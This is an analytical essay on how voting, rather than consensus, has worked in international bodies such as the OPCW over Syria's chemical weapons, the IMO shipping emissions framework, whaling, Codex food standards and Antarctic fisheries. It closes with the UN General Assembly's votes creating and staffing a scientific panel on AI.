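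The case also began with consensus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes. The OPCW's Executive Council agreed on a destruction plan without a vote, and the UN Security Council, including Syria's main ally, Russia, endorsed it unanimously. Syria gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept part of its programme secret. It carried out more than 300 chemical attacks between 2014 and 2018, by The Trench's count.

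### From vetoes to votes

Russia at first agreed that investigators should name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2015 the UN and the OPCW set up a joint inquiry, which usually blamed Syrian forces. Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017, after the inquiry had held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that further Russian vetoes blocked attempts to replace the inquiry.

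Eleven governments then asked for a special session of the OPCW's conference, where Russia has one vote and no veto. The conference met in June 2018 and had to vote even on its agenda, which passed by 98 to 9. Syria, the accused state, was one of the nine, and under strict consensus it could have prevented the others from discussing the subject. The conference rejected five amendments, none of which got more than 23 votes, and gave the OPCW's staff the power to name those responsible for attacks in Syria.

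Russia argued that the conference lacked this power because only the Security Council can take coercive measures against states. Iran made a similar argument. McLeish reports in *Chemical weapons* that Syria listed eight objections, including that the sponsors had used threats and intimidation. Russia may have believed its legal argument, but accepting it would have returned the decision to the Security Council, the only body where Russia had a veto.

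The conference voted on several related proposals over the next five years:

| Date | Proposal | Yes–no–abstain | Yes, share of votes cast | Yes, share of all 193 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Name those responsible for attacks | 82–24–26 | 77% | 42% |
| November 2018 | Review the new power before using it (Russia and China) | 30–82–31 | 27% | 16% |
| November 2018 | Budget for 2019, with money for the investigators | 99–27–18 | 79% | 51% |
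| April 2021 | Suspend Syria's voting rights | 87–15–34 | 85% | 45% |
| November 2023 | Restrict chemical exports to Syria | 69–10–45 | 87% | 36% |

The last figures come from The Independent's *Members of global chemical weapons watchdog vote to keep Syria from getting*. Between 2018 and 2023, the sponsors of action against Syria won a growing share of the votes cast, but by 2023 only about a third of all member states voted with them.

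The Trench compared how each government voted in June 2018 and April 2021. Eight switched from no to abstaining and two from no to yes. None switched from yes to no, but six switched from yes to abstaining. The Trench warned that governments in the Global South might stop taking sides if they came to see these votes as a contest between West and East, and that this would damage the legitimacy of the process. The 45 abstentions in 2023 are consistent with this warning, but the Arab League had readmitted Syria that May, which gave some governments a separate reason to abstain.

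### Budgets and payments

The governments that had opposed the June decision then tried to keep its cost out of the budget, which members had usually agreed by consensus. In October 2018, the draft budget received 27 votes in the Executive Council, with 5 against and 8 abstentions. That was 84% of the votes cast but one short of the 28 required. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that in November the Council passed, by 29 votes to 3, a proposal to pay for the investigators partly from an old cash surplus. The conference then adopted the budget easily.

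China complained that the budget should have passed by consensus instead of being "forced to a vote". Russia denied wanting to paralyse the OPCW and said it was looking for a budget everyone could accept (Sanders-Zakre, 2019, *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference*). But Russia and Iran had proposed amendments that would have removed most of the investigators' funding, so consensus would probably have meant a budget without the investigators.

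Later budgets went to a vote too. The Trench found that some governments used these votes to record unrelated complaints, for example about how little the OPCW spent on peaceful chemistry. A no vote on the budget is therefore an unreliable measure of opposition to the investigators.

An adopted budget obliges all members to pay their share, including those that voted against it. A government could withhold just the part meant for the investigators with little risk of losing its vote, because the OPCW, like the IAEA, suspends voting rights only when a member's arrears reach two years' contributions. A government that withheld 5% of its bill every year would take 40 years to reach that limit.

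The winning side has also paid extra. By May 2026, 34 governments and the EU had given or pledged €64.3 million to a voluntary fund for the missions in Syria, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Thirty-two of the 34 had voted for the June 2018 decision. The exceptions were the Philippines, which voted against it but supported the suspension in 2021, and Armenia, which opposed the suspension. Neither was on the March 2026 donor list. The fund pays for more than attribution, but the pattern suggests that governments that push a decision through should expect to pay much of its cost.

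### Naming the attackers

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team has issued five reports on seven attacks. In the first, from April 2020, the team held the Syrian air force responsible for two sarin attacks and one chlorine attack at Ltamenah in March 2017. In later reports, it blamed the air force for attacks in Saraqib and Douma, and the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack in Marea. In the latest, from January 2026, it concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder on a cave system in the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026).

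Assad's government refused to cooperate with the team but could not stop its work. The team used witnesses, samples and other evidence it could get without entering Syria, and it needs only "reasonable grounds" for a conclusion, a lower standard than proof in a criminal court. The June decision produced results without Syria's compliance because it mainly instructed the OPCW's own staff. An outvoted state can much more easily obstruct a decision to inspect a building.

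Syria also kept using the parts of the OPCW that suited it. Four days after the budget vote of November 2018, Syria and Russia accused rebels of a chlorine attack in Aleppo, and Syria asked the OPCW to investigate. The request went to the older fact-finding mission, which does not assign blame. Western governments suspected the incident was staged. The mission later reported that it could not establish whether anyone had used chemicals as a weapon.

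### Reviews without a final document

The members hold a conference every five years to review the Convention. The November 2018 conference was the first to end without an agreed document. Syria opposed any mention of the joint inquiry's findings, and Russia and the Western governments blamed each other for the failure. The next one, in May 2023, also ended without agreement.

China had warned that voting on the budget could "compromise" the 2018 review. The vote may have soured the mood, but members would have disagreed about Syria's attacks anyway, because they had to decide whether to mention them. A dispute over Palestine was unrelated to the voting. The United States would not recognise Palestine as a member, and its demand for a footnote saying so helped to hold up the report of the annual conference the same month. The Trench lists the question of Palestine among the reasons the review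 failed.

The failed reviews left members without a common statement of priorities, but they did not change members' obligations. The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, two months after the second failed review.

### Syria under two governments

In July 2020, after the first report on the Ltamenah attacks, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind them and all the weapons it still had, and to resolve the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election and hold office, the first time the OPCW had imposed such a penalty. Quinn and Masterson (2021) report in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* that negotiations on a text all could accept had failed.

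Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and The Algemeiner's *Syria Loses Chemical Weapons Watchdog Voting Rights After Poison Gas Findings* (2021) called the suspension "largely symbolic". Syria had little to fear from losing one vote among 193 when its ally could block Security Council sanctions. It completed none of the three measures in the more than three and a half years between the suspension and Assad's fall.

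Syria began to cooperate soon after Assad's government fell in December 2024. On 8 February 2025 the OPCW's Director-General met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus. The Director-General brought a member of the attribution team, the first to enter Syria. The new authorities recognised the organisation's mandates and promised to cooperate, and inspectors began visiting sites that March. By May 2026 they had been to more than 20 sites, interviewed former weapons experts, received 37 boxes of documents and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In June, Syria amended its declaration to include facilities and munitions that Assad's government had concealed.

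Syria was still far from full compliance. The OPCW suspected more than 100 locations besides the 26 that Assad's government had declared. Nineteen of the 26 questions that its staff had raised about the declaration remained open, the same number that the 2020 ultimatum had covered, although the staff had since closed some and added others. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the army had opened an investigation. Security threats had interrupted the inspectors' work in the spring, and Syria lacked equipment and trained people. These problems were mostly due to a lack of capacity, whereas Assad's government had deliberately obstructed the inspectors.

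Syria has nevertheless regained its rights. The 2021 decision required the Director-General to report that Syria had completed all three measures before its rights could be restored, and in May 2026 he reported that it had completed none. But the members had already changed that requirement in November 2025, when the conference adopted the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) by consensus. That decision let the Council restore the rights after considering "any progress made" and declared that this set no precedent. Brazil withdrew its proposed amendments and dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025).

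The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, exactly six years after issuing the ultimatum. Taha (2026), in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, reports that 67 members sponsored the decision and that the Council adopted it by consensus. On the same day, the Council approved a plan for verifying the destruction of weapons at Al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, stresses that Syria's remaining obligations stay in force and that the decision does not affect the criminal responsibility of those behind the attacks.

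### The vote or the change of government

The change of government explains the cooperation much better than the votes do. Syria concealed weapons under the consensus decisions of 2013 and continued to do so after the votes of 2018 and 2021. It opened its sites within months of Assad's fall, with no change in the voting record. In the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Council credited the "new political situation" after more than 11 years of obstruction, roughly the first five of which came before the June 2018 vote.

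The new government also had strong reasons to cooperate that did not depend on the OPCW. Assad's forces had used chemical weapons against areas held by his opponents, so disclosure incriminated the new leaders' enemies. Al-Sharaa also wanted better relations with the West. The day before the Council restored Syria's rights, Washington announced it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to Newsday.

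The suspension may have given Syria a small additional incentive to cooperate. Syria co-sponsored the decision of November 2025, so it evidently wanted its rights back. But the new authorities had promised to cooperate eight months before the Council first encouraged members to reconsider the suspension, and they would probably have admitted the inspectors even without it.

The June 2018 vote may have made this cooperation more useful, because a team with years of evidence was ready to work with the new authorities. They accepted the team's mandate, although Syria under Assad had voted against creating the team and his officials had called it politicised. Syria's view of the team's legitimacy therefore depended on who was governing rather than on the 82 to 24 vote.

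### Did voting split the organisation?

The OPCW did become more divided, as the objectors say, but the split began before the June vote. Russia vetoed the joint inquiry in November 2017. In March 2018, Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. A month later, Dutch intelligence caught Russian military officers preparing to hack into the OPCW's networks. A consensus text on Syria would not have settled any of these disputes.

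The votes spread the quarrel to routine business, above all the budget, but the damage has been smaller than the objectors feared. No state has left the Convention. In November 2025 the conference adopted the budget for 2026 and 2027 without a vote and appointed a new Director-General by acclamation. Some states dissociated themselves from particular decisions: Russia from the budget; China, Iran and Russia from the annual report; and the United States from Iran's election to the Council. Dissociation lets a government record its objection without forcing a vote or blocking the decision.

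The supporters' claim that consensus had protected Syria is convincing for the period after 2017, when Syria and Russia could have stopped any finding at the OPCW by objecting. It is less fair for the earlier years, when consensus produced the destruction plan and Russia agreed to the joint inquiry. Consensus stopped working once the inquiry repeatedly blamed Syria, Russia's ally.

It is harder to tell whether the findings deterred anyone. Most of the known attacks took place before June 2018, but Assad's forces had retaken much of the country by then and had less reason to use chemical weapons.

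### Russia's seat and the next investigation

Russia kept its seat on the Executive Council for the first five years of the dispute over the June decision. It lost the seat in November 2023, at the first election it contested after invading Ukraine, when it received 65 of the 66 votes it needed. The invasion is a more likely cause than the votes on Syria. Russia failed to regain the seat in 2024, in 2025 and at the conference session that opened on 23 November 2026. According to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*, Poland got 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46.

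Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, blamed an "unfair voting formula" that had forced Russia's supporters to vote for its rivals, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*. The figures support his description of the rule, since the three candidates got 274 votes between them, the total that 137 ballots with two names each would give. On that assumption, 46 ballots named Russia and one of its rivals, and 91 named both rivals. But the rule did not decide the result, because Poland and Estonia would still have had 91 votes each without Russia's supporters, nearly twice Russia's 46.

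Tarabrin also complained that countries with shared military commitments now hold more than a third of the Council's 41 seats. If so, they have the 14 members needed to block any decision of substance, but they cannot pass one without the support of many others. A working group on the election rules had failed to reach consensus by November 2025, and the conference extended the group's mandate for another year.

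The Council seats matter more now because members may soon have to decide whether the OPCW should investigate Russia. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British delegation endorsed a Ukrainian report that Russian forces are using riot control agents on the battlefield, which the Convention forbids, and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible. The June 2018 decision already lets the Director-General provide experts to a state that is investigating an attack on its own territory and asks for help. But the attribution team's own mandate covers only Syria, so an independent investigation in Ukraine would presumably need another decision.

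The outcome of such a vote would depend heavily on abstentions. If the 91 governments that apparently voted for both of Russia's rivals supported an investigation and the other 46 opposed it, the proposal would get 66.4% of the vote and fail by one vote. If one of the 46 abstained instead, it would pass. Governments that back Russia in a secret ballot may well prefer to abstain in a public one, and only ten governments openly voted against the export restrictions on Syria in 2023.

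## Shipping, whaling and food standards

The IAEA and the OPCW address most of their decisions to governments. Other technical bodies make rules that governments apply to companies, and governments that object to those rules have responded in different ways. Opponents of a climate rule for shipping have twice postponed the deciding vote. Whaling countries exempted themselves from a ban, and Japan eventually left the organisation. Several large meat importers ignored a food standard they had opposed.

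### A shipping vote postponed twice

The IMO's Net-Zero Framework would make large ships use gradually cleaner fuel and charge those that miss the targets. The money would reward low-emission ships and help poorer countries. The framework would amend Annex VI of MARPOL, which deals with air pollution. According to the IMO, its environment committee can approve a draft by a simple majority of the member states voting, but adoption takes two-thirds of the Annex VI parties present and voting. Annex VI has 108 parties.

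On 11 April 2025 the committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16. Gabbatiss (2025), in *Q&A*, counts 25 abstentions. Saudi Arabia had asked for the vote, which the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, had wanted to avoid. The American delegation had walked out earlier that week. The abstainers included Pacific island states that thought the text too weak, so abstaining did not necessarily mean sympathizing with the opponents.

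The 63 votes were 80% of those cast, above the two-thirds needed for adoption. If eleven supporters had changed sides, the framework would have failed with 52 votes to 27, or 65.8%. Under a simple majority rule, 24 would have had to change sides. The two-thirds threshold is supposed to protect governments from being overruled, but it also meant that anyone trying to stop the framework had fewer than half as many governments to win over.

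The United States pressed other governments to oppose the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) emissions plan. In August 2025, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025), all members of the US cabinet, declared that the country would accept no environmental agreement that burdened it unfairly. *US Threatens Visa Curbs, Sanctions For Nations That Back IMO Emissions Plan* (Shakil and Baertlein, 2025) describes the threats that followed in October. Tristan Smith, a shipping researcher at University College London, told the Baltic Exchange that these threats "were effective at changing positions". He is probably right, but this is hard to confirm because governments rarely admit to giving in to threats. Some also doubted that there would be enough clean fuel.

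The committee met again that October to adopt the framework. On the last day Brazil proposed a roll-call vote on adoption, according to Herbert Engineering's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief*, which says the opposition was close to the one-third it needed. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year, as Singapore had earlier suggested, and the committee voted on that motion first. It passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight members absent, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. S&P Global notes that adjourning required only a simple majority, or 54 votes. If four governments had voted no instead of yes, the motion would have failed on a 53–53 tie.

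The October tally does not show how a vote on adoption would have gone, but it does set some limits:

| How the governments that voted in October might have voted on adoption | Yes–no | Share of yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 57 against, all 49 in favour, abstainers abstain again | 49–57 | 46% | Fails |
| The same, but all 21 abstainers in favour | 70–57 | 55% | Fails |
| All 21 abstainers and 15 of the 57 in favour | 85–42 | 67% | Passes |

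To adopt the framework, its supporters therefore needed votes from governments that had just chosen to postpone the decision. This was possible because some of them had supported it before. According to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*, China and India had backed the draft in April and now voted to postpone it, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea went from supporting it to abstaining. Only the 108 parties to Annex VI could have voted on adoption, so at least 19 of the 127 governments in the October count would have been excluded, and the result would have depended partly on which side they were on.

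Hill Dickinson's *IMO's Net-Zero Framework* says that governments seemed keen to avoid adopting the measures by a slim majority. One practical reason, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, is that governments with half of the world's tonnage could still have cancelled the result by objecting in writing. Liberia and Panama, which have two of the largest fleets, later joined the American push to consider alternatives, according to a US statement reported in Schuler's (2026) *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*.

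Opponents had also tried to change how the framework would enter into force. Several delegations wanted explicit acceptance instead of the usual tacit procedure, so that the rules would bind nobody until two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of world tonnage, had accepted them. The committee came close to voting on this, but BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) says that the adjournment came first. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, was relieved because the draft's fixed dates began as soon as the 16-month tacit procedure ended, so explicit acceptance might have made some duties retroactive.

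### The demand for consensus

In spring 2026 a group of mostly oil-producing states, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, insisted that any framework should rest on consensus. According to National Law Review, they said the current one lacked the consensus needed for effective implementation. They were in effect claiming that outvoted states comply less, and they expected to be outvoted themselves. Their prediction is hard to distinguish from a threat, so it is weak evidence of what they would do once the rule applied. Saudi Arabia had also asked for the vote in April 2025 and made the motion that led to the one in October, so it evidently did not object to voting as such.

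A larger majority would not settle other objections, just as it would not have settled Russia's objection to the OPCW's powers in 2018. Slaughter and May's *The IMO's carbon pricing impasse* describes unease about a UN body charging private companies, which no such body has done before. By late 2026 several delegations argued that compulsory payments fall outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could choose to use the annex for this purpose.

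By September 2026, observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central pricing system, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). No vote tested that estimate. Only the adjourned session could adopt the framework, and the IMO gave the day it was due to resume, 4 December, to the regular committee instead. The opponents therefore did not need to win another vote. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that governments put the decision off until the following year, and Arab News gives the new date as October 2027.

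The delay also changed what governments are negotiating. Carbon Brief's *UPDATED* (2026) describes a compromise text that the committee approved as a basis for further talks. The text replaces the two sets of emission targets with a single set that would later split in two. It does not specify the date of the split or the target numbers. Companies could invest in clean shipping projects, perhaps at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The measures would start in 2029 at the earliest.

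Even this text may not get a majority. The island states had wanted a charge on all emissions and already regarded the 2025 framework as a compromise. Tonga objected to parts of the new text, and Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, spoke of going to the International Court of Justice. Softening a text to win over oil producers can lose the votes of states that want stricter rules, so compromise does not always broaden support.

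No rule has been adopted, so no outvoted state has had to decide whether to comply. Tacit acceptance encourages states to resist before the vote, as they did here, but most amendments meet no such resistance. Stricter limits on exhaust gases in the North-East Atlantic were on the agenda of the same October session, and the committee adopted them at its next one. The two-thirds rule and tacit acceptance applied to both proposals, but the North-East Atlantic limits did not threaten any state's oil exports.

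### Whaling after the moratorium

The International Whaling Commission voted on 23 July 1982 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. It needed three-quarters of the votes cast for or against and got 78%, so it would have failed if two of the abstainers had voted no. Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union, Iceland, Brazil, Peru and South Korea voted against.

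Whaling countries had grounds for complaint apart from the voting threshold. The commission's membership had roughly doubled in a few years, mostly through countries that did not hunt whales, and its scientific committee had not recommended a general ban. Japan argued that the majority had turned a body founded to manage whaling into one that abolished it. Even a 90% majority would have done little to answer that objection if it had been made up of the same new members.

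Of the seven, Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union filed objections within the 90 days and were exempt. Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan withdrew its own after the United States threatened to cut its fishing rights in American waters, and stopped commercial whaling by 1988. Norway kept its objection, paused commercial hunting, and resumed it in 1993. It has recently killed roughly 400 to 600 minke whales a year. Iceland filed no objection but left the commission in 1992, returned ten years later with a reservation against the moratorium, and has hunted on and off since. Brazil and South Korea ended their commercial hunts.

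Commercial whalers killed more than 10,000 whales a year in the early 1980s. By the early 1990s the annual total was below 1,000, including whales killed under research permits. The ban had passed over the objections of the main whaling countries, yet catches fell by more than 90%. Scarcer whales, falling demand for the meat and years of quota cuts by the commission also contributed to the decline. In Japan's case, the American threat mattered more than respect for the majority. Without that threat, Japan could lawfully have continued whaling under its objection.

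Japan also used the whaling convention's research exemption, which lets governments issue permits to kill whales for science. It began issuing them in 1987 and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for scientific research. Japan obeyed, stopped whaling there for a season, and then started a new programme with a smaller quota.

In September 2018, Japan asked the International Whaling Commission to allow some commercial whaling again and to make its catch rules easier to amend. The proposal needed three-quarters of the vote but got 40%, with 27 votes in favour, 41 against and 2 abstentions. At the same meeting, opponents of whaling proposed a sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which also failed, with 39 votes in favour and 25 against, or 61%. The ban on commercial whaling had been adopted under the three-quarters rule in 1982,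 and the same rule now kept it in place because neither side could reach the threshold without votes from the other.

Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. In 2018, its last full year as a member, it killed about 640 whales, 333 of them in the Antarctic. In the first years after leaving, it killed about 300 a year, all in its own waters. It added fin whales, a larger species, to the hunt in 2024.

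The departure thus roughly halved Japan's catch. Japan lost the research exemption along with its membership, and without it an Antarctic hunt would have been legally risky. The hunt was also expensive, and few Japanese still ate much whale. The exit would still have lowered a count of compliant members, because as a member Japan could claim to respect the moratorium while killing about twice as many whales as it did after leaving.

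### A food standard adopted by two votes

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies set up in 1963, writes international food standards. Its members are supposed to make every effort to reach consensus before they vote. In July 2012, after years of deadlock, they voted on limits for ractopamine in meat. Farmers give this drug to pigs and cattle to make them grow leaner. The limits passed by 69 votes to 67, with 7 abstentions.

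The expert committee that advises Codex had found these limits safe. The European Union's food safety agency disputed the basis for them, noting that the only study of the drug's effects on people involved six healthy young men. Critics raised other objections, such as the drug's effect on animals. Members were therefore deciding a scientific question and a question of values in a single vote, and a two-vote margin could not settle either question.

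Codex standards are voluntary, but under WTO rules a country whose food laws follow them is presumed to be acting lawfully. A country with stricter laws may have to justify them scientifically. The vote therefore gave meat exporters a stronger case against import bans.

The EU and China kept their bans on ractopamine, and Russia became stricter. From December 2012 it demanded proof that imported meat was free of the drug, and in February 2013 it shut out most American meat. Russia had joined the WTO only the previous August, so it tightened its rules just when the Codex limits should have begun to restrain it. But the United States had also just imposed sanctions on Russian officials, and many observers saw the meat ban as retaliation.

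Taiwan, which is not a Codex member, instead relaxed its ban on ractopamine. Its legislature allowed traces in beef within three weeks of the vote, and the government allowed them in pork from 2021. Taiwan was under American pressure to open its market, and the new limits gave its government a respectable reason to do so, even though the vote was narrow. That vote was not enough to persuade governments that wanted to keep their bans.

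An earlier case suggests that a larger majority would not have changed the EU's policy on ractopamine. In 1995 Codex adopted standards for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Canada then challenged the EU's hormone ban at the WTO and won. The EU kept its ban and accepted punitive tariffs on more than $100 million of its exports a year. A government that defies a WTO ruling despite tariffs is unlikely to give way because a voluntary standard passed by forty votes instead of two. No country is publicly known to have brought a WTO case over ractopamine, perhaps because the hormone case achieved so little.

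The selection problem is unusually clear here because the EU and China had banned ractopamine before the vote and opposed the standard for that reason. Their later conduct shows that the vote did not change their position, but not that being outvoted made them less cooperative.

### What consensus costs in the Antarctic

The commission that manages fishing in the seas around Antarctica has 27 members and decides matters of substance by consensus. In 2009 its members agreed to aim for a network of protected areas by 2012. Since then they have created only one large area, in the Ross Sea, in 2016. China and Russia had both held out, and to win their agreement the sponsors accepted a zone for research fishing and an expiry date after 35 years.

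China and Russia have blocked the other large proposals, for East Antarctica, the Weddell Sea and the Antarctic Peninsula. By the end of 2025, members had discussed the East Antarctic proposal every year for more than a decade. Support from 25 of the 27 members, or 93%, would be enough to adopt an area under any rule short of unanimity or consensus.

Existing rules can lapse in the same way. Until 2024, one measure spread the catch of krill, small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat, over several parts of the South Atlantic. Members could not agree to renew it. In 2025 the fleet concentrated on the waters near the Antarctic Peninsula and, for the first time, reached the limit for the whole region months early.

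Consensus also protects members accused of breaking the rules. In January 2020 a New Zealand air patrol photographed a Russian vessel, the *Palmer*, in an area closed to fishing. Russia denied the charge and blocked the consensus needed to add the ship to the commission's list of illegal fishing vessels. The OPCW would have had the same difficulty with Syria if it had required consensus.

A vote might not have protected the blocked areas, because the Antarctic treaty lets a member exempt itself from a conservation measure within 90 days, even one adopted by consensus. If the commission adopted the areas by 25 votes to 2, China and Russia could opt out and fish there, perhaps more than before, because the other fleets would have left. But Norway catches the most krill, and an area that bound Norway, South Korea and Chile would still protect a good deal. It is unclear whether several areas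 that the two objectors might ignore would be better than one that every member has accepted. Support for the several areas could also break down if complying fleets saw the exempt ones profit.

### How firms respond

Shipping companies have no vote at the IMO, but their ships must meet its standards. The state where a ship is registered, the flag state, certifies that it does, and the states whose ports it visits can inspect it and detain it if it does not. An owner who finds a flag state too strict can change flags in a few days, but the ship must still enter the ports where it delivers goods. MARPOL's port checks also cover ships from countries that are exempt from a rule because they objected to it, so an owner gains little by registering in one of them. Only ships that trade entirely between the ports of objecting countries could avoid the rule.

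Meat companies responded to their customers in much the same way. American law allows ractopamine, and the United States had won the Codex vote, yet the pork producer Smithfield moved about half of its production away from the drug in 2013 to supply China and other markets. Its competitors Tyson and JBS followed in 2019, when disease had killed much of China's pig herd and Chinese demand for imports was high. These companies changed their practices because of the losing side's import rules, not the international standard.

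Customers can also make up for a missing rule. Since 2018, most krill companies have voluntarily stayed away from some penguin colonies during the breeding season, under pressure from environmental groups and retailers. These companies can abandon the promise at any time, and it does not bind companies that never made it.

Rules affect long-lived investments even before they are adopted. Large ships last about 25 years, so an owner who orders one now has to guess what the IMO will require in the 2040s. According to Gabbatiss, the 2025 framework would charge ships $380 a tonne for emissions above the easier of two targets and $100 a tonne for emissions between the two. For 2028, the targets were 4% and 17% below the usual emissions intensity, and for 2035 they were 30% and 43% below it. A ship that emits 40,000 tonnes a year on ordinary fuel would pay about $1.1 million for 2028 and, if prices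 stayed the same, about $5.1 million for 2035.

Suppose a cleaner ship would save its owner $5 million a year in charges but cost $3 million a year more to finance and run. An owner who is certain that the framework will apply would buy it, but one who thinks the chance is 50% would expect to save only $2.5 million a year in charges and would order the conventional ship. The owner breaks even if the chance is 60%. A government that opposes the framework can therefore influence what shipyards build by keeping its adoption in doubt.

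Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (2026) reports that, before the December talks, nine industry bodies asked governments for internationally applicable rules. After the talks failed, the International Chamber of Shipping said that certainty was urgently needed to unlock investment worth billions, according to The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that with every year of delay, owners order more ships that will burn fossil fuels for decades.

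Not every company wants the rule, however. Large container lines, whose investors care about climate policy, have generally favoured a global framework, while some of the biggest tanker companies had "grave concerns" about it. Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again* reports that some owners who had invested heavily in ships powered by liquefied natural gas sided with the opponents. A company's position depends largely on the ships it has already bought, and a company that bought ships expecting the rule to fail will lobby against it.

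Shipowners still face emissions rules while the global charge is delayed. The EU already regulates emissions from ships that call at its ports, and according to National Law Review, companies can expect differing regional requirements. If more regions follow, a shipowner in a country that helped block the global charge may have to pay several regional charges that its own government had no vote on.

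## Bodies that assess AI today

The Codex vote on ractopamine mixed science with values, but governments have mostly kept the two separate when dealing with AI. Several international bodies assess the technology, but few can order governments or companies to act on their findings. A government or company that dislikes a finding can still withhold its endorsement, money or cooperation.

### The vote on the UN's scientific panel

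The 40 experts on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus as a strong signal to the world.

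The United States let the resolution on the AI panel through without demanding a recorded vote, presumably by choice. At the same meeting, it demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions.

Six months later, in February 2026, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote on the 40 names the Secretary-General had proposed. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

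The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained of "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. Secretary-General António Guterres replied that the 40 members came from a pool of more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies.

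The complaint about selection was new, because nobody had been selected in August 2025. But the United States could have raised its complaint about the UN's competence then, and the panel's mandate had not changed since. Either the consensus hid an existing American objection, or the American position hardened over the winter. In both cases, the absence of a vote in August did not reliably show whether the United States, the largest AI power, accepted the panel.

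The 117 votes for the appointments were 98% of the yes and no votes but only 61% of the UN's 193 members, because 72 governments did not vote. The appointments would have failed under a rule requiring two-thirds of all members, or 129 votes. The 72 were not necessarily opponents, since many delegations may have skipped a meeting they expected to be a formality. Uruguay, speaking for the main bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

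Ukraine's abstention shows that a vote tally can reveal little about motives. Ukraine supported the panel and had joined the EU's statement welcoming it. It abstained because it saw a possible conflict of interest in the Russian expert's links to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name and approve the other 39. Separate votes would have allowed that, but they would also have let a majority remove candidates for political reasons and upset the required balance of regions and sexes.

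### Forty experts and no voting rule

The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), does not specify how many of the 40 members must agree before the panel adopts a finding, and it does not mention dissent. It confines the panel to non-military AI and to reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It also provides for two elected co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and requires members to disclose conflicts of interest.

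Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments settled for a vague text after failing to agree on detailed principles. The AI panel has to set its own rules for writing and approving reports, whereas at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) an assembly of all member governments sets them. After the February vote, Britain urged the AI panel's new members to agree on how they would handle disagreements and to publish the procedure.

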